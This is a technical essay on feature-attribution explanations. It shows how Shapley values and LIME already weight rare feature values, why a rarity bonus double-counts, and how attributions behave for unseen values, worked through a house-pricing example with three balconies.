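If she asks why her house costs at least 900,000, all four features are necessary, and Icard's model favours the rarest, the balconies. If she asks why it costs at least 600,000, any one feature would have been enough, and both models favour a common one such as size. If she asks why it costs at least 800,000, any three would have been enough. The same rule applied in the four-urn game, where people favoured the rare draws even though they were not necessary. The question in the original example is only why the house is "very expensive", so the best answer depends partly on what price counts as "very expensive".

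She might also be asking about the price as an amount, without a threshold. Icard and colleagues leave such outcomes to future work, but the correlation model can handle them because Quillien (2020) defines its score using standard deviations, which exist for prices as well as for wins and losses. Suppose 1 house in 100 has three balconies, 30 in 100 have each of the other advantages, and all these features occur independently. If the owner imagines houses in these proportions, the balconies' correlation with the price is only 0.12, compared with 0.57 for each other feature, because three balconies are too rare to explain much of the variation in prices.

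If she instead imagines houses close to her own, with *s* at 0.73, the balconies score 0.55 and the others 0.48. The houses she imagines now often have three balconies, but the balconies are still the feature most often missing from them. The preference for the rare feature therefore depends on how closely the imagined houses resemble hers. The value of 0.73 comes from games of chance, and people may imagine houses differently.

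Other pricing models might combine features differently. One might add value for balconies only if the location is excellent. Another might add a single luxury premium if a house has either a recent renovation or three balconies. "Cite the unusual feature" is good advice for the first model but poor advice for the second, because the house would have received the premium for its renovation anyway. The owner cannot tell from a list of attributions which of these rules the model follows.

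### Explanations that help the listener

These models describe how people judge causes, but not why anyone would want to hear about the strongest one. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) measures an explanation by how much it improves the results of the listener's decisions.

In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby under a thatched roof, knows about the thatch and the drought but not whether either causes fires. If the thatch was a cause, hearing so is useful to him because he can replace his roof. The person explaining the fire works out what Bob would conclude from each possible answer and chooses the one that would help him most, while counting length and complexity against an answer. Bob can then draw further conclusions from her choice of this answer over the others, and none of this reasoning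 requires thatch to be unusual.

Often the speaker doesn't know what decision the listener will face. For these cases, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to control the outcome, and they model this as a game. The listener chooses one factor to change. He scores a point for every possible situation where changing that factor would change the outcome, and each point is weighted by how likely the situation is.

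In the two-box game where the player needs both colours, changing the green draw changes the result whenever the other ball is blue, so the green draw scores 0.9. The blue draw scores only 0.1. When either colour is enough, the scores swap, because changing the green draw matters only if the other ball isn't blue. A listener who doesn't know the rules would therefore benefit most from hearing about the rare green draw in the first game and the common blue draw in the second. Harding and colleagues conclude that the known effects of norms on causal judgements can emerge from ordinary cooperative conversation.

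The four features of the balcony house have equal control, since removing any one of them lowers the price by 100,000, whatever else the house has. The best feature to name can therefore depend on what the owner already knows. Harding and colleagues point out that "I was just in Rome" is a poor explanation of a suntan for a friend who already knew about the trip. Similarly, the balconies are the most useful answer for an owner who had already allowed for the other three features. An estate agent who specialises in houses with many balconies might learn more from hearing about the renovation.

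Older experiments also support a link between abnormality and what the listener knows. *Attribution in conversational context* studied how people fit explanations to what the person asking already knows, and concluded that the results favoured Hilton and Slugoski's model over Kelley's.

### "Because it is big"

People also value causes that apply to many cases. "It is expensive because it is big" helps an owner predict the prices of other houses, while "because it has three balconies" applies to very few of them. Molnar noticed that this preference conflicts with the preference for abnormal causes. He thinks abnormal causes make better explanations than general ones, and that a general cause is a good explanation when nothing abnormal is present.

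A cause can be general without being common, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Quillien and Lucas describe a general cause as one that would have led to the outcome even if circumstances had been somewhat different. Oxygen is common, but it is not a general cause of fires, because it is usually present without one. In the two-box game where the player needs both colours, the rare green draw is the more general cause, because it leads to a win nine times in ten, while a blue draw does so only one time in ten.

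In the simplified house example, the four features are equally general in this sense, because each adds 100,000 to any house that has it. They differ in how often the owner can use what she learns. She needs to know about floor area to estimate the prices of her neighbours' houses, but if she already knows about it and wants to understand why her own house exceeded her estimate, she needs to hear about the balconies. The urn experiments can't show which aim people have when they ask about a price, because participants judged a finished game and had nothing to predict afterwards. An explanation that gives two or three reasons can include both floor area and balconies.

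### Do language models choose causes as people do?

A website could use a language model to turn a list of attributions into a sentence or two, and the model would select which causes to mention. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with people on 144 stories about causes, taken from 20 research papers. For each story, 25 people answered a yes-or-no question about whether a particular person or event had caused the outcome. Nie and colleagues sorted the stories into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", and checked how often each model's answer matched the story's category.

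Of the language models, GPT-4 agreed with people most often, but only on 43.1% of the stories. The three categories were almost equal in size, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed on about 35%. The stories varied in six factors, including whether an event was normal and whether both causes were required. The language models weighted these factors quite differently from the way people did.

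All of these language models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Overall agreement also doesn't reliably show whether a language model would describe the balcony house as a person would. A better test would use four versions of the same story, varying whether the cause is rare or common and whether both causes are required or either is enough. A language model that always named the rare cause would match people's answers when both causes were required, but not when either was enough.

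## How Shapley values already favour rare feature values

Attributions may already depend on how common each feature value is before anyone turns them into a sentence, and Shapley values usually do. The bonus that Honegger wants for unusual features would correct an omission only if the attributions did not already reflect rarity.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's contribution is the profit with her minus the profit without her, and it can depend on who else is there. Her Shapley value is a weighted average of her contributions to all possible groups of colleagues. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in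 *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an equivalent method. If the employees arrive one at a time in random order, an employee's Shapley value is the change in profit when she arrives, averaged over all possible orders.

In a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Most models cannot price a house from only some of its features, so the software has to fill in the rest. It takes the missing values from *background data*, a set of reference cases such as past sales. For each background house, it combines the features known so far with that house's values for the others, and then it averages the model's predictions for all these combinations. Call this average v(*S*) when the software knows the features in the set *S*. With only two features, A and B, the Shapley value of A is

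φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

as *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) writes it out. The first bracket is the change when the software reveals A before B, and the second is the change when it reveals A after B. With *n* features, the formula becomes

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(*S* and *i*) − v(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

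In any single order, each change starts where the previous one ended, so the changes sum to v(everything) minus v(nothing). This is the prediction for the house minus the average prediction for the background houses. Shapley values average the changes over all orders, so they have the same sum. Game theorists call this property *efficiency*.

### A premium for rarity in linear models

The effect of rarity is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose the model adds 2,000 for each square metre, the background houses average 100 square metres, and the house has 130. Before the software knows the size, floor area contributes 200,000 on average. Afterwards it contributes 260,000. The change is 60,000 in every order, because no other feature affects this part of the sum. So in general

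attribution = coefficient × (value − background average)

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the same formula for independent features. The formula also holds for correlated features if the software fills in missing values without regard to the known ones. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) works through an extreme case, in which a model adds two yes/no features that are each present half the time and always agree. Each feature's Shapley value is still the feature's own value minus one half.

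The background average of a yes/no feature coded as 1 or 0 is its prevalence *p*, the share of background houses that have it. If the feature adds *w* to the price, its attribution is *w*(1 − *p*) for a house that has it and −*wp* for a house that doesn't.

Now suppose that 2% of houses have three balconies, 50% have a recent renovation, and a house with both gets an attribution of 20,000 for each. The model would price an otherwise identical house about 20,408 lower without the balconies (20,000 / 0.98) and 40,000 lower without the renovation (20,000 / 0.5). The renovation's full effect is therefore almost twice that of the balconies, although their attributions are equal.

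An attribution counts only what the house has beyond the average. The gap arises because the average prediction already includes half the value of a renovation (20,000) but only a fiftieth of the value of the balconies (408).

This weakens the original balcony example, in which the balconies tie with other features and are then said to deserve extra credit. If the tied numbers are Shapley values, the balconies' number already includes extra credit for rarity. The previous section's simplified house, in which each advantage adds 100,000, has no such tie. With all houses as background, its balconies get 99,000 because 1 house in 100 has them, and each of the other features gets 70,000 because 30 in 100 have it.

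The premium has a ceiling, because 1 − *p* can never exceed 1. If only one house in 1,000 had three balconies instead of one in 50, the balconies' attribution would rise only from 20,000 to 20,388. A feature that 98% of houses have gets just 2% of its effect, so the premium is better described as a discount for common values than as a bonus for rare ones. Rare absences also count heavily. If 98% of houses have central heating, a house without it gets a negative attribution of 98% of the heating's effect.

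### The exam example, calculated

Molnar's exam example involves an interaction, because studying matters only if the teacher asks questions. In *Human-friendly Explanations*, he blames the lack of preparation if the teacher questions 95% of students, but he blames the questioning if she questions only 2%.

An unprepared student has a 10% chance of passing when questioned. For the calculation, we assume that half of the students are unprepared, that prepared students pass 90% of the time when questioned, and that the teacher questions prepared and unprepared students equally often.

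| | Teacher questions 95% | Teacher questions 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing, nothing known | 0.525 | 0.990 |
| Known only that he faces questions | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Known only that he is unprepared | 0.145 | 0.982 |
| Both known | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| **Attribution to being questioned** | **−0.035** | **−0.686** |
| **Attribution to being unprepared** | **−0.390** | **−0.204** |

With the strict teacher, learning that the student faces questions lowers his chance by 0.025 if it comes first and by 0.045 if it comes second, an average of 0.035. With the lenient teacher, learning this lowers his chance by 0.49 if it comes first or 0.882 if it comes second, an average of 0.686.

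The largest attribution moves from the lack of preparation to the questioning, just as Molnar's judgement does. The attribution method has no added bonus for abnormality, and the two cases use the same model and differ only in their background data.

However, the questioning doesn't have to be rare to have the larger effect. If the teacher questions a share *q* of students, the attributions are −0.7(1 − *q*) for being questioned and −0.2(1 + *q*) for being unprepared, so being questioned has the larger effect whenever *q* is below about 56%. A teacher who questions every other student isn't behaving abnormally, but being questioned still gets −0.35, compared with −0.30 for being unprepared. The 56% threshold depends on the two assumed figures.

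### Where Shapley values and people disagree

The student fails only if two conditions both hold, and many of the cases in which people favour the rare cause have the same structure. In experiments by Icard and colleagues, people favoured the more common cause when either event was enough to produce the outcome. Shapley values do not reproduce this reversal.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, work through the simplest case. A model outputs 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. Hiding either input leaves the output unchanged, so methods that hide one feature at a time wrongly give both a contribution of zero. Shapley values avoid this mistake by averaging each input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs can be revealed. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected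 output is 3/4 before either is revealed. Revealing the first input raises it to 1, so that input contributes 1/4 and the second contributes nothing. Each input's average over the two orders is 1/8.

The same reasoning applies when one input is rare and the other common. Whichever input appears first still gets the whole gap, so their Shapley values are always equal. Participants in Icard and colleagues' experiments, however, rated the common event higher.

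The disagreement also appears in the simplified house when the owner asks about a threshold. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* derives separate Shapley values for a model's score and for a yes-or-no decision that depends on whether the score reaches a threshold. If the output is whether the price is at least 900,000, all four advantages are necessary, and the balconies get 0.351 while each of the others gets 0.216. Icard's model also ranks the balconies first. If the output is whether the price is at least 600,000, any one advantage is enough and each gets 0.085, whereas Icard's model and the correlation model both favour a common feature.

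### Rare values near the average

For a yes/no feature, the rarer value is the one farther from the average. When a feature has more than two values, a rare value can be close to the average or even equal to it. In a market where 49% of homes are studios of 40 square metres, 49% are villas of 240, and 2% are houses of 140, the average size is 140 square metres. If the model adds 1,000 per square metre, size gets an attribution of 100,000 for a villa, −100,000 for a studio, and zero for a house, even though houses are by far the rarest of the three.

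Size still influences the price of a mid-sized house, even though its Shapley value is zero. The house is worth 100,000 more than it would be as a studio and 100,000 less than it would be as a villa, and these differences cancel out. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a person of average height and weight gets zero for both when the reference case is the average person.

The cancellation depends on the predicted price rising in a straight line with size. If the model also added 30,000 for mid-sized houses because buyers compete for them, a mid-sized house's size would get an attribution of 29,400, which is the 30,000 minus the 600 that this premium adds to the average prediction. Rarity then affects the attribution because the model prices mid-sized houses differently.

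A feature value therefore gets a large attribution when its effect differs greatly from the average effect. Rare values often have such effects, but not always, and common values such as the size of a villa can get large attributions too. Attributions alone can't identify statistically abnormal values, so anyone looking for them has to check how often each value occurs.

### What an explicit bonus does

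Honegger doesn't say how a method should raise the importance of unusual features. One way is to multiply each attribution by the surprisal of its feature's value, then rescale the results to keep the original total. Surprisal also appears in later scores that use logarithms of probabilities, but an example with two features is enough to show the problem with this version.

The surprisal of three balconies is −log₂(0.02), or about 5.64 bits, and that of a renovation is −log₂(0.5), or 1 bit. Multiplying each attribution of 20,000 by its surprisal gives 112,877 for the balconies and 20,000 for the renovation. Rescaling these to a total of 40,000 gives the following result.

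| | Balconies | Renovation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price without the feature | 20,408 | 40,000 |
| Shapley value | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Shapley value reweighted by surprisal | 33,980 | 6,020 |

After the reweighting, the balconies appear to matter more than five times as much as the renovation, although losing the renovation would cost the owner almost twice as much as losing the balconies. The two features already had equal Shapley values, because the background data made rarity count once. The reweighting puts the balconies ahead by counting rarity again through the surprisal.

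The exam example shows the same problem. For the lenient teacher, reweighting changes the attributions from −0.686 and −0.204 to about −0.845 and −0.045. The student would conclude that his lack of preparation hardly mattered, even though preparing would have raised his chance of passing under questioning from 10% to 90%.

Rescaling can even turn an advantage into a disadvantage. Suppose the balconies get 20,000 and poor condition, which half of all houses share, gets −30,000, for a total of −10,000. Multiplying by surprisal gives 112,877 and −30,000, which have a positive sum. To restore the total of −10,000, the software has to multiply both by a negative number, which puts the balconies at −13,620 and poor condition at +3,620. Rescaling the positive and negative attributions separately would avoid this, but it would still count rarity twice.

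The bonus would not help the mid-sized house among studios and villas either. Its size is as rare as the three balconies, but the bonus would multiply zero by 5.64, which is still zero.

### WeightedSHAP changes different weights

*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) changes the weights used in the Shapley value, but it doesn't add such a bonus, because its weights have nothing to do with rarity. A feature's contribution can depend on how many other features the model already has. The Shapley value averages the contributions separately for each number of features and gives each average the same weight. Kwon and Zou argue that some of these averages carry more information than others, so their method learns the weights from data.

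They judge an ordering of features by how quickly it recovers the prediction. The software reveals the features from most to least important, records how far the expected prediction is from the actual one at each step, and adds up these distances. In simulations with two correlated features, the Shapley value sometimes ranked the less informative feature first, and did so more often when the correlation was stronger.

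Kwon and Zou give up efficiency to gain this freedom, so their attributions need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. They argue that the total is not essential, because multiplying every attribution by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. That is reasonable for a website that shows only a ranking, but an owner who sees the attributions as amounts of money will expect them to add up.

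The learned weights cannot favour the balconies in the linear house model. If the features are independent, the balconies and the renovation each add 20,000 whether the software reveals them first or last, so any weighted average leaves them tied. In the exam example with the lenient teacher, being questioned lowers the chance of passing by 0.49 when revealed first and by 0.882 when revealed second, while being unprepared lowers it by 0.008 and 0.4 respectively. Being questioned has the larger effect at either position, so no choice of weights could change which feature ranks higher.

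### Choosing what to compare with

The choice of background data has a much larger effect, and it can make the balconies stand out without misreporting the model. The table gives the attributions for the same house and model. In this model, the balconies add 20,408 and the renovation adds 40,000.

| Background data | Balconies | Renovation |
|---|---|---|
| All houses | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| One plain house with neither feature | 20,408 | 40,000 |
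| Each feature present half the time | 10,204 | 20,000 |
| Renovated houses, 2% with three balconies | 20,000 | 0 |
| A street where 80% have three balconies and 50% are renovated | 4,082 | 20,000 |

All five rows are correct Shapley values, and each pair adds up to the gap between the house's price and the average price in its background. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the Shapley value is provably unique only after someone chooses how to treat missing features. Different choices give different results, and some use the known features to help fill in the missing ones.

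Using a single reference house removes the advantage that rare values get, but someone has to choose the house, and the choice can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues show this with a model that uses a person's height, weight and gender, and a reference case in which every feature is zero. Being male gets an attribution of zero if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the model's prediction is the same. Chen and colleagues therefore prefer to average over many reference cases.

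Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method corresponds to the third row, because it treats all values of a feature as equally likely. They chose this in order to be "equally interested in each feature value's contribution". Their method gives the renovation about twice as much as the balconies, in line with the full effects. Both teachers in the exam example would get the same answer, so Molnar's contrast would disappear.

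The owner who expected 800,000 has a different background in mind. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares Shapley variants, including one that draws its background only from cases with particular predictions. For the simplified house, priced at 900,000, that background could be the houses that the model prices at 800,000. These houses have exactly three of the four advantages. If the advantages occur independently, about 93% of them lack the balconies, because the balconies are so rare.

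The balconies then get about 93,400 and the other three features about 2,200 each, which adds up to the 100,000 that surprised her. This is close to what Honegger wanted, and it is faithful to the model as long as the website states the comparison, as in "Compared with other houses priced at 800,000, the balconies added 93,400." Without the comparison, the number would mislead her.

But users may not benefit from a carefully chosen background. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who saw explanations based on eight Shapley variants. None of the variants improved the analysts' performance, although the explanations made them more confident. The reviewers were assessing risk, and nobody asked them what outcome they expected, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit for an owner with a specific comparison in mind.

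Even when analysts have settled on a background, software often uses only a small sample of it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeatedly explained the same predictions with fresh samples of 100 background cases, a size that SHAP's official tutorials often use. For one rejected loan application, the three most important features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another. Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all such differences to the background sample, because SHAP's estimation also involves other random choices.

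The tie between the house's two features is just as fragile. In a random sample of 100 houses, the number of renovated ones typically differs from 50 by about five, which moves the renovation's attribution by about 2,000. The balconies' attribution typically moves by less than 300, and about one sample in eight contains no three-balcony house. The feature ranked first would therefore depend mostly on whether more or fewer than half of the sampled houses had a renovation. If a website listed only the top feature, the choice between the two would be almost random.

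### How LIME treats rare categories

LIME, the other method that Honegger tested, has no comparable tendency to favour rare categories. Both LIME and SHAP explain a prediction as a constant plus one amount for each feature, so *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, places them in one family, but they calculate these amounts differently.

According to *LimeOut* (2020), LIME computes how often each category occurs in the training data. It then generates artificial cases and codes each of their values as 1 if it matches the case being explained and 0 if it doesn't. After collecting the model's predictions for these cases, LIME fits a linear model that predicts them from the ones and zeros, giving more weight to cases that resemble the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attributions.

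A coefficient of this kind estimates the difference between having the value and not having it. For the model in the table above, LIME would give about 20,408 for the balconies and 40,000 for the renovation, provided that it treats both as categories and generates enough cases. In any model that only adds up the effects of independent features, a category's Shapley value is its LIME coefficient multiplied by 1 − *p*. The category's frequency affects how many artificial cases contain it, and so how precise the estimate is, but not the difference being estimated. The rarity bonus that Honegger requests would therefore not count rarity twice here, but the result would still misstate what the model does.

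LIME's explanations also may not reflect that a number is rare. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) explains that the standard software divides numerical features into ranges by default, while some other versions use different ranges or none. The usual ranges are quartiles, which each hold about a quarter of the training data. Suppose 45% of houses have no balcony, 35% have one, 18% have two and 2% have three. The quartile boundaries fall at zero and one, so houses with two or three balconies are grouped together as "more than one". For a house with three balconies, LIME would then report the effect of having more than one, even though 90% of the houses in that range have only two.

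Before the model can price an artificial case, LIME has to turn the range back into a specific number. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describes drawing the number from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the range, while *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes drawing it uniformly. With either method, the model may have to price a house with 2.4 balconies, so the attribution for the real house's three balconies can depend partly on the model's prices for houses that cannot exist.

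## What attributions say about feature values the model has never seen

A house cannot have 2.4 balconies, but that number lies between counts the model has seen. In Honegger's version of the example, the house has three balconies, which is outside the range the model has seen. The attribution method still divides the predicted price among the features as it would for any other house.

Suppose half of the training houses have no balcony, 30% have one and 20% have two, so the average is 0.7. Each balcony adds 20,000 to the price of these houses, and several models all learn this perfectly. With the training houses as background, two balconies get an attribution of 26,000 in every model, which is the 40,000 they add minus the 14,000 that balconies add to the average house. The models disagree only when a house has three balconies, which no training house has.

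A linear model extends its line. It adds 60,000 for three balconies, so their attribution is 46,000. It would also add 600,000 for thirty.

A decision tree sorts houses into groups using a series of tests, such as whether a house has more than 1.5 balconies, and predicts one price for each group. According to *Decision Trees*, part of the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, the software normally places thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the training data. The highest possible threshold for balconies is therefore 1.5, so a house with three is grouped with the two-balcony houses. Its balconies receive an attribution of 26,000. The manual describes trees as "not good at extrapolation", but Olivier (2018), in *Difference between linear model and tree-based regressor?*, a reply on the library's mailing list, points out that this can be a benefit because, for example, a tree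 will not predict six stars out of five.

Another kind of model uses indicators, which are columns that contain 1 if a house belongs to a category and 0 if it doesn't. Programmers often leave out the column for one category, the reference, because a house with zeros in all the other columns must belong to it. A model might have indicators for one balcony and for two, with no balcony as the reference. scikit-learn's *OneHotEncoder*, which creates these columns, stops with an error by default when it meets an unknown category. If the programmer tells it to ignore unknown categories, it fills the columns with zeros, so the three-balcony house gets the same values as a house with none. The attribution is −14,000, and the owner reads that her three balconies lowered the price.

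InterpretML's *EBM Internals* describes a model that looks up an amount for each feature and adds the amounts together. The model gives an unseen category an amount of zero, unless the programmer asks for an error instead. The amounts for known categories average zero, so the model treats an unseen count of three balconies like an average count.

| Model | Treats three balconies like | Attribution | Change from an identical house with two |
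|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Three, on the same line | 46,000 | +20,000 |
| Decision tree | Two | 26,000 | 0 |
| Lookup table with balcony counts as categories | The average | 0 | −26,000 |
| Indicators with no balcony as the reference | None | −14,000 | −40,000 |

All four attributions are faithful to their models, but no sale supports the figures in the last column. The models fit the training data equally well, and would fit test data with the same range of balcony counts equally well. The gap of 60,000 between the highest and lowest attributions comes entirely from how the models handle a value they have never seen. Honegger's bonus for unusual features would increase the magnitude of either the 46,000 or the −14,000, depending on which model the website used.

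A good fit to familiar cases is weak evidence that a model will extrapolate well. *TabularMath* (2026) turned 114 mathematical problems into tables in which a fixed rule determines every answer, and nearly all the test answers lay beyond the range of the training answers. With 128 training rows, TabPFN v2.5 was the only method designed for tables that typically did better than guessing the average, and it got only 7.8% of the out-of-range answers exactly right. *From Tables to Time* (2025) traces a similar weakness in an earlier version of TabPFN to its pretraining, which mostly rewarded predictions within the range of known outcomes. Both papers concern unseen outcomes, so they apply most directly if the three-balcony house should cost more than any house in the training data.

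### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The attributions above are *marginal* Shapley values, which fill in missing features with values from the background houses, regardless of the known features. *Conditional* Shapley values average only over cases that share the known feature values.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe the conditional calculation as a process of elimination. The software starts with all the training cases and the model's average prediction for them. It then reveals the features of the explained case one at a time, in a random order. After revealing each feature, it deletes the cases with a different value for that feature, recalculates the average, and attributes the change to that feature. As before, each feature's final attribution is its average over all possible orders.

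Suppose a model predicts house prices from size alone. It predicts 500,000 for large houses and 300,000 for small ones. Half of the houses are large, so the average prediction is 400,000. One large house has a number of balconies that no other house has.

- If the software reveals size first, only large houses remain and the average rises to 500,000. Size gets 100,000. Revealing the balconies then changes nothing.
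- If it reveals the balconies first, only this house remains and the average again rises to 500,000. The balconies get 100,000, and size gets nothing.

Size and balconies therefore get 50,000 each, although the model ignores balconies. The marginal version gives 100,000 to size and zero to balconies, because changing the balcony count never changes the predicted price.

The conditional result is calculated correctly, since someone who knew only the balcony count could look up the one house that has it and correctly predict 500,000. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues that the conditional version is the right one for finding out which features carry information about the prediction. But if the data included a unique registration number, it would carry the same information, and size, balconies and registration number would get 33,333 each. An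 owner would learn little from that about why the model predicted this price.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value of a case is unique, all its features get equal attributions, whatever the model computes. In real data on 442 diabetes patients, their linear model used only three of ten measurements, yet the conditional version gave credit to the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten measurements got identical attributions. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature it is supposed to ignore.

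When few houses share a value, each of them has a large influence on the attribution. If one other house has the same balcony count and is small, the balconies' attribution falls from 50,000 to zero, and if two small houses share the count, it falls to −16,667. With a hundred houses sharing the count and no connection between balconies and size, it is typically within about 5,000 of zero. Conditional Shapley values can therefore give a rare value a high attribution simply because it singles out a house. This differs from the premium for rarity in the previous section, because a feature gets no credit in a linear model unless it affects the price.

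These calculations also assume that the house being explained is in the data. A new house with three balconies would match no training house, so the software would have nothing to average. One remedy is to accept near matches. Sundararajan and Najmi counted values as equal if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other, and found that the choice affected the attributions. Neither setting would help here, because a difference of one balcony is about 1.3 standard deviations in the example above.

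Another remedy is to estimate how the missing features are distributed, given the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this with models pretrained on many tables, because the true distribution is usually unknown. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that conditional attributions inherit the estimator's errors. If the training data only includes houses with at most two balconies, the estimator has to extrapolate from them to how large three-balcony houses tend to be. The attribution then depends on both this extrapolation and the pricing model's.

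### Prices for houses that do not exist

Marginal Shapley values have the opposite fault, because they mix the explained house's features with those of background houses, which can create impossible combinations. If the software puts three balconies on a tiny studio, the model still returns a price, and that price affects the attributions.

Suppose the size-only model would price a small house with three balconies at 900,000, which nobody has noticed because no such house exists. Revealing the three balconies first now raises the average from 400,000 to 700,000, because the software adds them to both large and small background houses. Revealing size afterwards lowers the average to 500,000. Averaged over both orders, the balconies get 150,000 and size gets −50,000. The owner would read that her house's large size lowered its price, although the model prices every existing house by size alone.

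Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also warn that marginal attributions can mislead when features are closely related. One variant in their study draws each missing feature separately, which creates even more unrealistic combinations. The analysts still rated it the clearest, so users may not notice when an explanation depends on such combinations.

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, measured how often impossible combinations of feature values occur and tried to remove them. In their main test, a loan model receives an applicant's age and life stage (young, middle or older). Age determines life stage, so a 35-year-old cannot be "older". They wrote the model so that its output for valid applicants depends only on whether they are over 50. For impossible combinations, the model adds an amount that depends on life stage, which they increased in steps. No real applicant has an impossible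 combination, so a sensible explanation should always rank age above life stage.

The test counted how many *coalitions*, meaning sets of features that the software treats as known, led to a violation of the rule.

| Method | Coalitions that broke the rule | Ranking as the hidden amount grew |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (marginal) | 31.8% | Shifted increasingly towards life stage |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% | Often put life stage first, but changed less |
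| ManifoldShap | 5.1% | Often put life stage first, but changed less |
| RelShap | 0% | Always put age first |

Kernel SHAP is a common way to estimate Shapley values, and ManifoldShap is designed to stay close to realistic data. RelShap instead takes explicit rules from the database and from patterns in the data, and fills in missing features only with values that obey them. Once an applicant's age is given as 35, the rules set the life stage to "middle", so revealing the life stage afterwards changes nothing.

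The test shows that impossible combinations can change which feature ranks first, and that enforcing the right rule prevents this. But Lee and colleagues designed the model to misbehave on exactly the inputs that their method removes. On nine other datasets, average violation rates ranged from 64% to 93%, depending on the method and which rules they counted. In most configurations, RelShap changed the feature rankings in over half of the cases by more than expected by chance. Most of these datasets had no known correct ranking to compare with, and nobody tested whether users found the new explanations better.

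RelShap's correction would not resolve the balcony example. If the software had a rule that only large houses have three balconies, it would no longer price the impossible small house. But three balconies would then imply that the house is large, so the two features would again get 50,000 each. RelShap also has an optional mode that traces a unique value back to its database record and fills in the other features from there. If the house is in the database, its unique balcony count would again lead to 50,000 each.

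Some combinations of feature values are impossible, while others are only missing from the data. By definition, a 35-year-old cannot belong to the "older" group, but a small house with three balconies may not have come up for sale yet. RelShap learns some of its rules from the data, which cannot distinguish the two cases. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a false rule from a small dataset would distort the explanations, and they ask users to inspect the rules.

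### What to add when a value is new

The simplest addition is a count, such as "no training house has more than two balconies". It needs no extra model and works for all four attributions in the first table. Software could also show the houses that a prediction relies on. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, explain a prediction by giving weights to training cases instead of features. They found that a few cases were often enough, without loss of accuracy. An owner who saw that every listed house had at most two balconies could work out that the model had extrapolated.

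Distance to the nearest training cases does not reliably indicate whether people will find an explanation good. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) recruited 175 people to rate 1,050 SHAP explanations of a model that estimates the chance of a football shot becoming a goal, and collected five ratings for each explanation. They then tested how often various scores ranked a well-rated explanation above a poorly rated one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Similarity to the training shots did so 39% of the time, and REX, a filter trained partly on human ratings, did so 64% of the time.

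This is not a strong argument against showing a count. The test shots came from Italy's top league and the training shots from four other top European leagues in the same season, so probably few test shots were as unfamiliar to the model as a third balcony. The ratings also measured whether people agreed with an explanation, and an owner may agree that three balconies added 46,000 even though the training data has no evidence about the third.

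An uncertainty estimate, like a prediction, can fail to reflect that a feature value is new to the model. *Predicting Residential Rents in Dakar Using Machine Learning* (2026) gives each rent a SHAP breakdown and an interval intended to contain 80% of actual rents, with a median width of 376,376 CFA francs. The intervals come from XGBoost, which normally uses decision trees, so if no training example had more than two balconies, a flat with three would get the same interval as an otherwise identical flat with two. The interval also applies to the whole rent, so it does not show which attribution is doubtful.

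*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives each attribution its own interval, to separate robust attributions from fragile ones. It compares the intervals with how much the attributions vary when the model is retrained on resampled data. But no resample would contain a sale of a house with a third balcony. Every retrained tree would still group the house with the two-balcony houses, and every retrained line would still continue upwards. The attributions could look stable only because retrained models of the same kind share an assumption. Comparing different kinds of model would be more informative, since it would reveal the gap of 60,000 in the first table.

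*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes refusing to give attributions when a model has too little relevant data. It separates *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcomes, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the user learns that the model lacks training instead of seeing a list of features. In a dataset of glass samples, SHAP attributed the most uncertain prediction mainly to barium content and refractive index. A plot of these two features showed that the sample was far from the training data.

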